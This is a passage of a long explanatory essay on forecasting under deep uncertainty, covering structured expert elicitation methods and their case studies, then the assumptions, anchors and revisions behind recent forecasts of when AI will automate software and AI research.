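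*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes how organisers prepare for an elicitation. They compile the existing evidence into a dossier, test the questions on a specialist who won't be on the panel, and train the experts. Many experts have never written down a probability distribution, so they practise first, sometimes on an unrelated subject such as the weather.

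People who give their best guess first tend to set their range too close to it. Someone who first says that a task needs 10³⁴ FLOP may add only an order of magnitude on either side, when they could just as easily have imagined 10³⁰. Interviewers therefore ask for a low and a high value before the middle one, usually the 5th, 95th and 50th percentiles. The experts then see what their answers imply, often next to other experts' answers, and can revise their own. They also record their reasons, which show whether two people disagree about the facts or have read the question differently.

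### Cooke's classical model

Around 1990, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for scoring experts. He called it the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical statistics. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not.

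Each expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, these should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Let M be the number of calibration questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ the share that should have. The calibration score is

probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

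This is roughly the chance that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would do at least this badly through bad luck. The information score rewards narrow distributions:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is interval i's share of the range of possible answers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over that range scores zero.

Suppose three experts each answer ten questions about percentages, and each gives ranges of about the same width every time.

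| Expert | Typical percentiles (5th, 50th, 95th) | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert A's ranges missed twice in ten questions. The ideal is one miss in ten, split evenly between the two sides, but a single miss can't be split, so two misses is as close as the score can register. Expert B's ranges are half as wide and missed four times. B scores twice as much as A for information but only an eighth as much for calibration, so B gets a quarter of A's weight. Expert C gets no weight because C's calibration score is below the analysts' minimum, here 0.01. With such a cutoff, experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run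 only by stating what they believe. The final forecast is a mixture of the experts' distributions with these weights.

The scores are less precise than they look. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed only in four of their medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the counting rule puts an exact hit in the lower of the two middle intervals. Hanea and Nane conclude that a difference of this size shouldn't count as evidence that one expert is better. It still affects the experts' weights, which are proportional to their scores.

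Scoring does, however, identify poorly calibrated experts. Among 322 experts in older studies, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual level at which statisticians reject a hypothesis. Fewer than 7% of combinations of experts scored that low. Among 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51%, clearly worse calibration in 8%, and about the same in the rest. This comparison is biased because it uses the same questions that determined the performance weights, but Hanea and Nane report that tests on held-out questions also favour performance weights.

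Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* covers 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Combining the experts' distributions and taking the median predicted the true values better than combining their medians, and weighting the experts by performance improved the predictions further. So asking experts for whole distributions helps even when the reader wants only a single number.

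### SHELF and IDEA

Other protocols rely on discussion. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, each expert first gives a distribution privately. A trained facilitator then leads a discussion of their differences, aiming for one distribution that everyone can accept. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views.

Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts study the problem alone and submit anonymous estimates, see how these compare, discuss them, and then give a second anonymous estimate. The organisers average the second estimates, with or without performance weights, so the experts don't have to agree.

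Soares and colleagues suggest that SHELF may suit questions about which little is known, because experts can learn from each other, but warn that aiming for consensus can make the final range too narrow. For the compute requirement, SHELF could produce a confident forecast halfway between the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, as quantile averaging does. IDEA would keep both views in the average. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions, and finding them is often the hardest part of Cooke's method.

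### Climate scientists on warming and ice

Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked each for a distribution of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the distributions overlapped, but one scientist gave a narrow range close to zero. Morgan and Keith showed the distributions side by side, so readers could see the dissent. A single average would have reduced it to a small bump at the low end. They asked no calibration questions, so they could not tell whether the dissenter deserved the same weight as the others or none.

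Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's method, with Cooke as a co-author. They held two-day workshops in Washington and near London, where 22 experts answered 16 calibration questions. For each of three ice sheets, the experts gave the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the contributions from snowfall, melting and ice flowing into the sea. One question about Greenland, reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, asks for the contribution in millimetres of sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C. Fixing the temperature kept the experts' views on climate sensitivity out of their answers about ice.

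| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets by 2100 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |

With other causes of sea-level rise added, the 95th percentile for 5 °C of warming was above two metres. For the ice sheets alone, the top of the comparable 66% range was almost three times the figure in the IPCC's 2013 report.

Equal weights would have made the 90% ranges very roughly twice as wide as those of the best-scoring weighted combination, but that combination gave weight to only two of the 22 experts. Bamber and colleagues used a lower cutoff of 0.01, which kept eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The combined score hardly changed (0.48 instead of 0.49), and the ranges became somewhat wider. The experts' calibration scores differed by seven orders of magnitude and their information scores by only a factor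 of three, so the weights depended almost entirely on calibration.

The organisers also had to discard answers from two experts who still misunderstood the questions after group discussion. On the second day, the experts saw the preliminary results, and few changed their answers. Their ranges were wider than those from a similar exercise in 2012, which Bamber and colleagues attributed to new research on how ice sheets might collapse. Nobody can check the forecast before 2100, so for now the study shows what specialists believe and is only indirect evidence about the ice.

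### Epidemic forecasts in early 2020

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions about COVID-19 up to the end of that year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). For each question, respondents gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table gives the share of people whose range contained it.

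| Group | UK deaths | UK infections | Fatality rate worldwide | Fatality rate in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 36% | 40% | 42% | 57% |
| Public, most numerate quarter | 16% | 12% | 10% | 27% |
| Public, all | 10% | 8% | 10% | 20% |

Recchia and colleagues recruited a loosely defined group of experts (statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists) through social media and gave them no training, so the results show how such a group forecasts without a protocol. The experts' median forecast for UK deaths was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346. They came closest on the UK's infection fatality rate, the anchor quantity, with a median of 9.5 deaths per 1,000 infections against a later estimate of 11.8. Imperial College had published an estimate of 9 per 1,000 the month before, which may be why they did best on it.

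McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed modellers of infectious disease in the United States 13 times between February and May 2020. The study had 41 participants, about 19 in a typical week, and combined their forecasts in an equally weighted mixture. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the mixture gave a 46% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year. The final count, 336,802, fell inside the forecast interval in all five surveys that included the question (a 90% interval in four and an 80% interval in the fifth). The 90% intervals for the following weekend's case count contained the outcome in all 13 surveys.

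The intervals contained the true value in all 13 attempts, which suggests that they were too wide. Pooling the forecasts of experts who disagree does produce wide intervals. Recchia's figures are for individuals, so pooling explains part of the contrast between the two studies. The modellers also got feedback. Their median for the week's cases was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys and 2.5% off in the other nine. Weighting the experts by performance did not improve the forecasts significantly, because the same people did not do well from one survey to the next.

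One of the questions, what share of infections had become confirmed cases, has no observable answer. The modellers' median estimates ran from 6% to 16%, in line with the computer models of the time. Most reconstructions made a year later put the number of infections in early March 2020 at 100 to 1,000 times what either the modellers or the computer models had estimated. The gap had narrowed by late April. But for several weeks the modellers and the computer models agreed while both were wrong by a factor of at least a hundred, and there was no published count that could have revealed the error.

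### One survey, two dates

Surveys of AI researchers skip most of the protocol. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

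Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. People may think of software when they hear "task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they hear "occupation". The choice of noun moved the date further than most changes to the inputs of Cotra's model. An elicitation with a trial run and discussion would probably have caught the conflict, though perhaps not resolved it. Until it is resolved, neither date is a good measure of what the researchers believe.

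### What the tournament's inputs show

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with inputs from superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament had 169 participants and asked them about the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and progress in algorithms, but not about the compute requirement. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions. With their medians, the chance that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%. It was 32% with their most aggressive inputs and 7% with their most conservative ones.

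The table extends both sets of inputs to 2040 at the growth rates that Hadshar lists.

| Input in 2040 | Cotra | Superforecasters | Difference (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $64 billion | $130 million | 2.7 |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gain from algorithms since 2025 | 20- to 180-fold | 660-fold | 0.6 to 1.5 the other way |

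Many forecasters estimated spending by starting from current costs and applying a modest multiplier. Some argued that costs had been stable for years at around $10 million, or that companies had been spending for status. Cotra instead worked backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative system. The price estimates differ partly because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra assumed that large buyers pay two to three times less.

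The superforecasters underestimated both inputs. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was above their 90% interval for 2024, and spending on the largest run had passed their forecast. Multiplying their figures for 2040 gives a largest run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than three times the size of the Grok 4 run. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would reach that size in under eight months after Grok 4. Cotra's price forecast was also too pessimistic, though closer. Her 2025 spending forecast of $1 billion was too high, because at her price it would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost eight times the Grok 4 run.

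The model's chance of about 35% by 2070 and the superforecasters' direct answer of 3.75% are answers to different questions. The model calculates when the compute becomes affordable, and Cotra makes an extra assumption to get from there to a working system. The direct question also defined transformative AI by its economic effect: a year in which world output is at least 15% above its previous peak. When the organisers asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally profound, the same group said 13% by 2070. So the stricter definition accounts for a factor of about 3.5, and a factor of 2.7 remains between 13% and 35%.

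The superforecasters probably did not believe the rest of the model. If they thought that transformative AI needed more compute than Cotra estimated, or that enough compute would not guarantee success, both their inputs and their direct answers could be sincere. Hadshar thinks it unlikely that they would have accepted the model's assumptions. But nobody asked them how much compute they thought transformative AI would need, so we can't tell which assumption they rejected from the gap between the model's forecast and their direct answers.

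Some of their answers conflict. They gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, although growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100. Such conflicts are common, as Recchia's respondents show. The British public's median number of infections multiplied by its median fatality rate gives 10,000 deaths, but its median direct forecast was 20,000. The experts' medians multiply to 38,000, and their median direct forecast was 30,000. The product of group medians need not exactly equal the median forecast, but comparing them is easy, and an organiser who does so during the exercise can ask people which answer they want to keep.

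### When no test question resembles the real one

Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, acknowledge that this creates a difficulty because people turn to experts when other data do not exist. Hanea and Nane rank the types of calibration question. The best ask for predictions in the same field whose outcomes will soon be known, and the last resort is known facts from a neighbouring field. For a new combination of parasite and oyster, for example, one study used questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

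The compute requirement has no closely related quantity on which to test experts. An organiser could ask how many FLOP next year's largest training run will use, or how much compute it will take to match a given benchmark score. Good answers would show that someone follows the industry closely, but would be little evidence that they can judge whether training a transformative system needs horizons of one second or one year. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and cite studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. So performance weights should not decide between the lifetime and evolution hypotheses. A test could still identify experts whose ranges are usually too narrow, which is useful when the true answer could be anywhere within 13 orders of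 magnitude.

Elicitation can still show which input people disagree about, even when it can't show who is right. In the tournament, the superforecasters differed from Cotra by almost three orders of magnitude on spending, an input that anyone could check within a few years. Before the tournament, a reader might have assumed that she and her critics differed mainly over brains. An organiser could go further and ask every expert for the brain's speed, the horizon length, each growth rate and a direct forecast of the date, then run the model once for each expert. If an expert's inputs imply 2040 but their direct forecast is 2090, they have a reason that the model leaves out, and the facilitator can ask what it is.

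The method reveals disagreement only about inputs that forecasters are asked about, and the tournament didn't ask about the anchor itself. It also misses mistakes that everyone shares. Cotra and the superforecasters both expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they have since 2020, so a panel of both would have disagreed only moderately about algorithmic progress, and all of its estimates would have been too slow.

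## Replacing the anchor with something measurable

There was no test for the compute requirement, so the AI Futures Project changed the anchor. Its forecasters kept Cotra's threshold calculation and her use of effective compute, but set the threshold by extending measured trends in AI capabilities instead of comparing AI with the brain.

The AI Futures Project also chose a nearer milestone than Cotra's. It mainly forecast an Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could have one years before it had a transformative AI, so an earlier date for an Automated Coder doesn't by itself contradict Cotra's forecast.

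### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first of these forecasts relied on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses a 50% success rate.

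Measurements of the horizon are not very precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. Even then, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. But a 2.3-fold error is little more than one doubling, so it would shift a forecast by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months.

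The anchor is now the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, asked in December 2025 whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, which take 3.4 years at four months each. That gap is a big improvement on Cotra's 22 orders of magnitude, but only if the doubling time stays constant.

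The group had already had this problem with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of how AI might reach superintelligence. One of the models behind the scenario gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A physicist who blogs as titotal objected that the curve had little support and largely determined the forecast whatever the starting horizon. The table shows why the starting horizon matters so little, assuming the next doubling takes five months.

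| Each doubling takes | Time for 15 doublings | Time for 25 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same time as the last | 6.3 years | 10.4 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 13.2 years | 41 years |

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so in the first row, an AI whose present horizon was a thousand times shorter would reach the goal only seven months later. In that row, no number of doublings could take more than 50 months in total.

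Eli Lifland, who built the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, agreed with some of titotal's criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. The group argues that the trend must eventually accelerate because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but it doesn't show that the curve bends before the horizon reaches the level an Automated Coder needs. A later bend would not affect the forecast date for that coder.

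The December 2025 AI Futures Model kept an accelerating curve but tied it to effective compute instead of calendar time. It estimates how much effective compute the leading company had when it released each past model and pairs those estimates with METR's horizons. It then extends the relationship to find the effective compute at which the horizon reaches the length required for an Automated Coder. Next, it fits a schedule for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which matches today's coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers) and reaches 100% at that level of effective compute. Finally, it runs forward in time, with AI speeding up the research that raises effective compute.

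With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put a similar milestone in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The group attributed about two of the five years to a weaker effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had assumed that software progress never gets harder, and no one in the group had noticed. Revised inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the compute that experiments use accounted for about a year each. Corrections to the model moved the group's forecast more than new evidence about AI did.

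The forecast was still sensitive to the shape of the curve. Thomas Kwa's February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reports that changing one input, which sets whether each doubling gets easier or harder, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The shift was smaller in Kokotajlo's own test. Assuming a constant doubling time moved the date five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 with the faster doubling time of recent models.

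*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change followed new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. By simple extrapolation, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and no measurement supports choosing one year over three.

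### Kwa's smaller model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built an alternative with eight, in about 15 hours, which leaves out time horizons altogether. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does half the tasks, people can put all their time into the other half, so L/(1 − f) is twice L. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher β makes software improvements harder to find as S rises.

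The second equation gives the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI does half the tasks, and σ is the logistic function, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The automation velocity, v, determines how steeply the curve climbs. Under Kwa's range for v, raising automation from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

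Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. AI never automates 100% of the work, and it can't make up for a shortage of human effort on one task by doing more of another. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa varied each input in turn while still sampling the others, much as a Sobol' index requires. Only β and v had much effect. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moved the median to 2034, and only a high β combined with a slow v moved it past 2036.

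The forecast no longer uses the brain as its anchor, but v now plays the same role. By Kwa's equation, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Kwa assumed that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the transition would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. According to Kwa, the two main uncertainties in such forecasts are how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks and how to measure algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress was also the input that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast.

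Lifland's December 2025 median for an Automated Coder, after adjustments, was also 2032. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses drawn from other timelines models and from asking around. Kwa also could not test the model on past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### Three anchors

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons alone and had added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates.

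The revenue anchor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. The relationship leaves out prices and how much compute a company uses to serve customers, which also affect revenue.

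Each forecaster runs the model once per anchor and combines the results in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on uplift. After some final adjustments by hand, they gave these dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
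| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Working the uplift anchor

The simplest version of the uplift anchor has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that the quantity above 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

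Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The quantity (uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

Changing the required uplift hardly matters. The full model's median is 32, which adds less than four months. Changing the present uplift matters much more:

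| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's trial, newly recruited developers | 44 |
| 1.2 | METR's trial, developers from an earlier study | 33 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for all AI research labour | 24 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

Disagreement now comes mainly from an uncertain fact about the present rather than one about the future. With these figures, the Automated Coder could arrive in autumn 2027 or in spring 2030.

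The sources at the two ends of the table both give biased measures of today's uplift. METR (2026) had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and some without. Newly recruited developers finished 4% faster with AI, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. The interval includes no speedup, which would make (uplift − 1) zero, and zero can't grow exponentially. METR thinks the true effect is larger, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take on tasks without it. The Anthropic survey is biased upward. In METR's earlier trial, developers took 19% longer with AI, and METR found that people's own estimates of their speedup are unreliable. METR (2026) also faulted an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

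The doubling time is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters corrected this to 3.5 months because the last survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. They answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of seven months, and the forecast implies more than 20. The value of work differs from coding speed, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but with a 20-month doubling time, uplift would take seven years to reach 20.

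Kwa's model contains the same curve. Its uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction automated, so (uplift − 1) equals f/(1 − f). Because f is logistic, this quantity grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. At Kwa's initial growth rates, it doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months, depending on v, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of the range. Much of the difference between 2028 and 2032 comes from this guess about the doubling time and from Kwa's stricter milestone of 99% automation, which corresponds to an uplift of 100.

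### Whether three agreeing anchors are three pieces of evidence

Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without first calculating the dates they implied, and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

Each calculation rests partly on separate evidence. METR's tasks, staff surveys and company accounts have little in common, so a fault in one of them can't explain rapid growth in all three. But each calculation also needs a threshold that nobody has observed, and one person guessed all three thresholds. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 will find a one-year horizon or an uplift of 20 more reasonable than the alternatives. The group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. It tried not to look at results while choosing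 inputs, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results first. All three anchors also feed into the same projections of compute and research staff, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, although both used the same three anchors and had the same data. Some of the gap comes from Lifland's allowance for flaws in the model, but the choice of forecaster still seems to matter more than the choice of anchor, as one would expect if much of the agreement among anchors came from the person guessing. A better test would have different people set the inputs for each anchor, without seeing one another's answers.

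### METR's estimate for Anthropic

New evidence on the forecasts came less than three months later. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

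The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and has risen by about 29 a year since October 2025. METR estimates the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

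How much of the acceleration comes from AI is a separate question. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

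Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's staff saw this evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

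Even the public statements about speed were hard to interpret. In August, Anthropic's public report described the speedup from AI as large but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

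### All the forecasters move to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives 1.72, which rounds to the same number. (With the 1.4 from all companies' models, it would be 1.3.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest of the group's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

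The update focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. It would need coding skill and what the group calls research taste, which is good judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret their results. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

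| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

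The methods agree within about a year and a half, but several of them depend on data from the same company, and the first two both use the AI Futures Project's account of research taste. The first method also discards more than 96% of the simulated futures and treats the rest as correct, as if the 1.7 were certain.

If a report like METR's were instead eight times as likely when the true speedup is at least 1.7 as when it is lower, the 4% would rise to 25%, still well short of certainty. Lifland and colleagues could fairly answer that the 4% deserves little trust because it came from a model that had just failed, but that failure is also a reason to distrust the dates the model gives after filtering. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion.

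### What the sceptics dispute

Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts, points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model, with no extra help from AI. A company would have good reason to give its researchers more compute if they became more productive, so Tadepalli expects faster growth in experiment compute to matter about as much as AI assistance.

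Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers productive enough to speed up software research 1.7 times. In Kwa's equation, labour's exponent is at most 0.35, so a speedup of that size through labour alone takes a productivity uplift of at least 4.6. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli calculated that it would take about 7. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, a conclusion Tadepalli doubts its staff would accept. Staff had reported speedups as high as 12-fold, but those figures came from informal polls on the company's chat system.

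OpenAI asked its researchers a better question: how much would they give up to use its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2? The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, and Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed, so 1.3 understates the total effect of AI. It is a better estimate of the acceleration since late 2025, though the survey was done at a different company.

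This is the strongest objection to the 1.7, and public evidence can't settle it because it lacks the compute figures needed to tell the two explanations apart. The acceleration itself is better supported. If extra compute caused much of it, progress would still be fast, but it would depend on the company's ability to keep buying chips rather than on AI improving itself.

Tadepalli's other main point is about the step after a Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. People who expect this to take longer often think that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report contains no evidence on whether it will.

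In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts most of the evidence but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration greatly change the date.

### What a measured anchor can and can't settle

The new anchors are much easier to test than Cotra's. Nobody checked her assumption about algorithmic progress against the record for about five years, while problems with the August forecast appeared in under three months. With Kokotajlo's three inputs, uplift should reach 3.3 by February 2027 and 6.3 by August 2027. Starting from 1.04, it would reach only 1.09 by February. A trial could easily distinguish 3.3 from 1.09 if developers agreed to do some of their work without AI.

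Finding such developers will get harder as AI becomes more useful, and other measures are getting worse too. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: the models already get most of the questions right. Time horizons become more expensive to measure as they lengthen, because METR has to pay people to do the longer tasks, and Kokotajlo worried that METR might have more or less given up measuring them by 2027. The companies also hold the best data and can choose what to publish.

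Forecasters still have to guess which value of a measure corresponds to the milestone, though for uplift the guess matters fairly little. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast date by less than four months, whereas requiring an 80% horizon of 100 years instead of one month delays it by more than three years. Research taste is harder to measure. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it, but on tasks with verifiable answers. Much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can check for months, such as whether a failed experiment deserves another attempt, and no published trend shows how quickly AI is improving at those.

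## Deciding while the quantity stays uncertain

People often have to act before anyone has narrowed down the anchor quantity. This matters only if a better estimate would change what they do, and decision theorists have a way to measure that.

### What knowing would be worth

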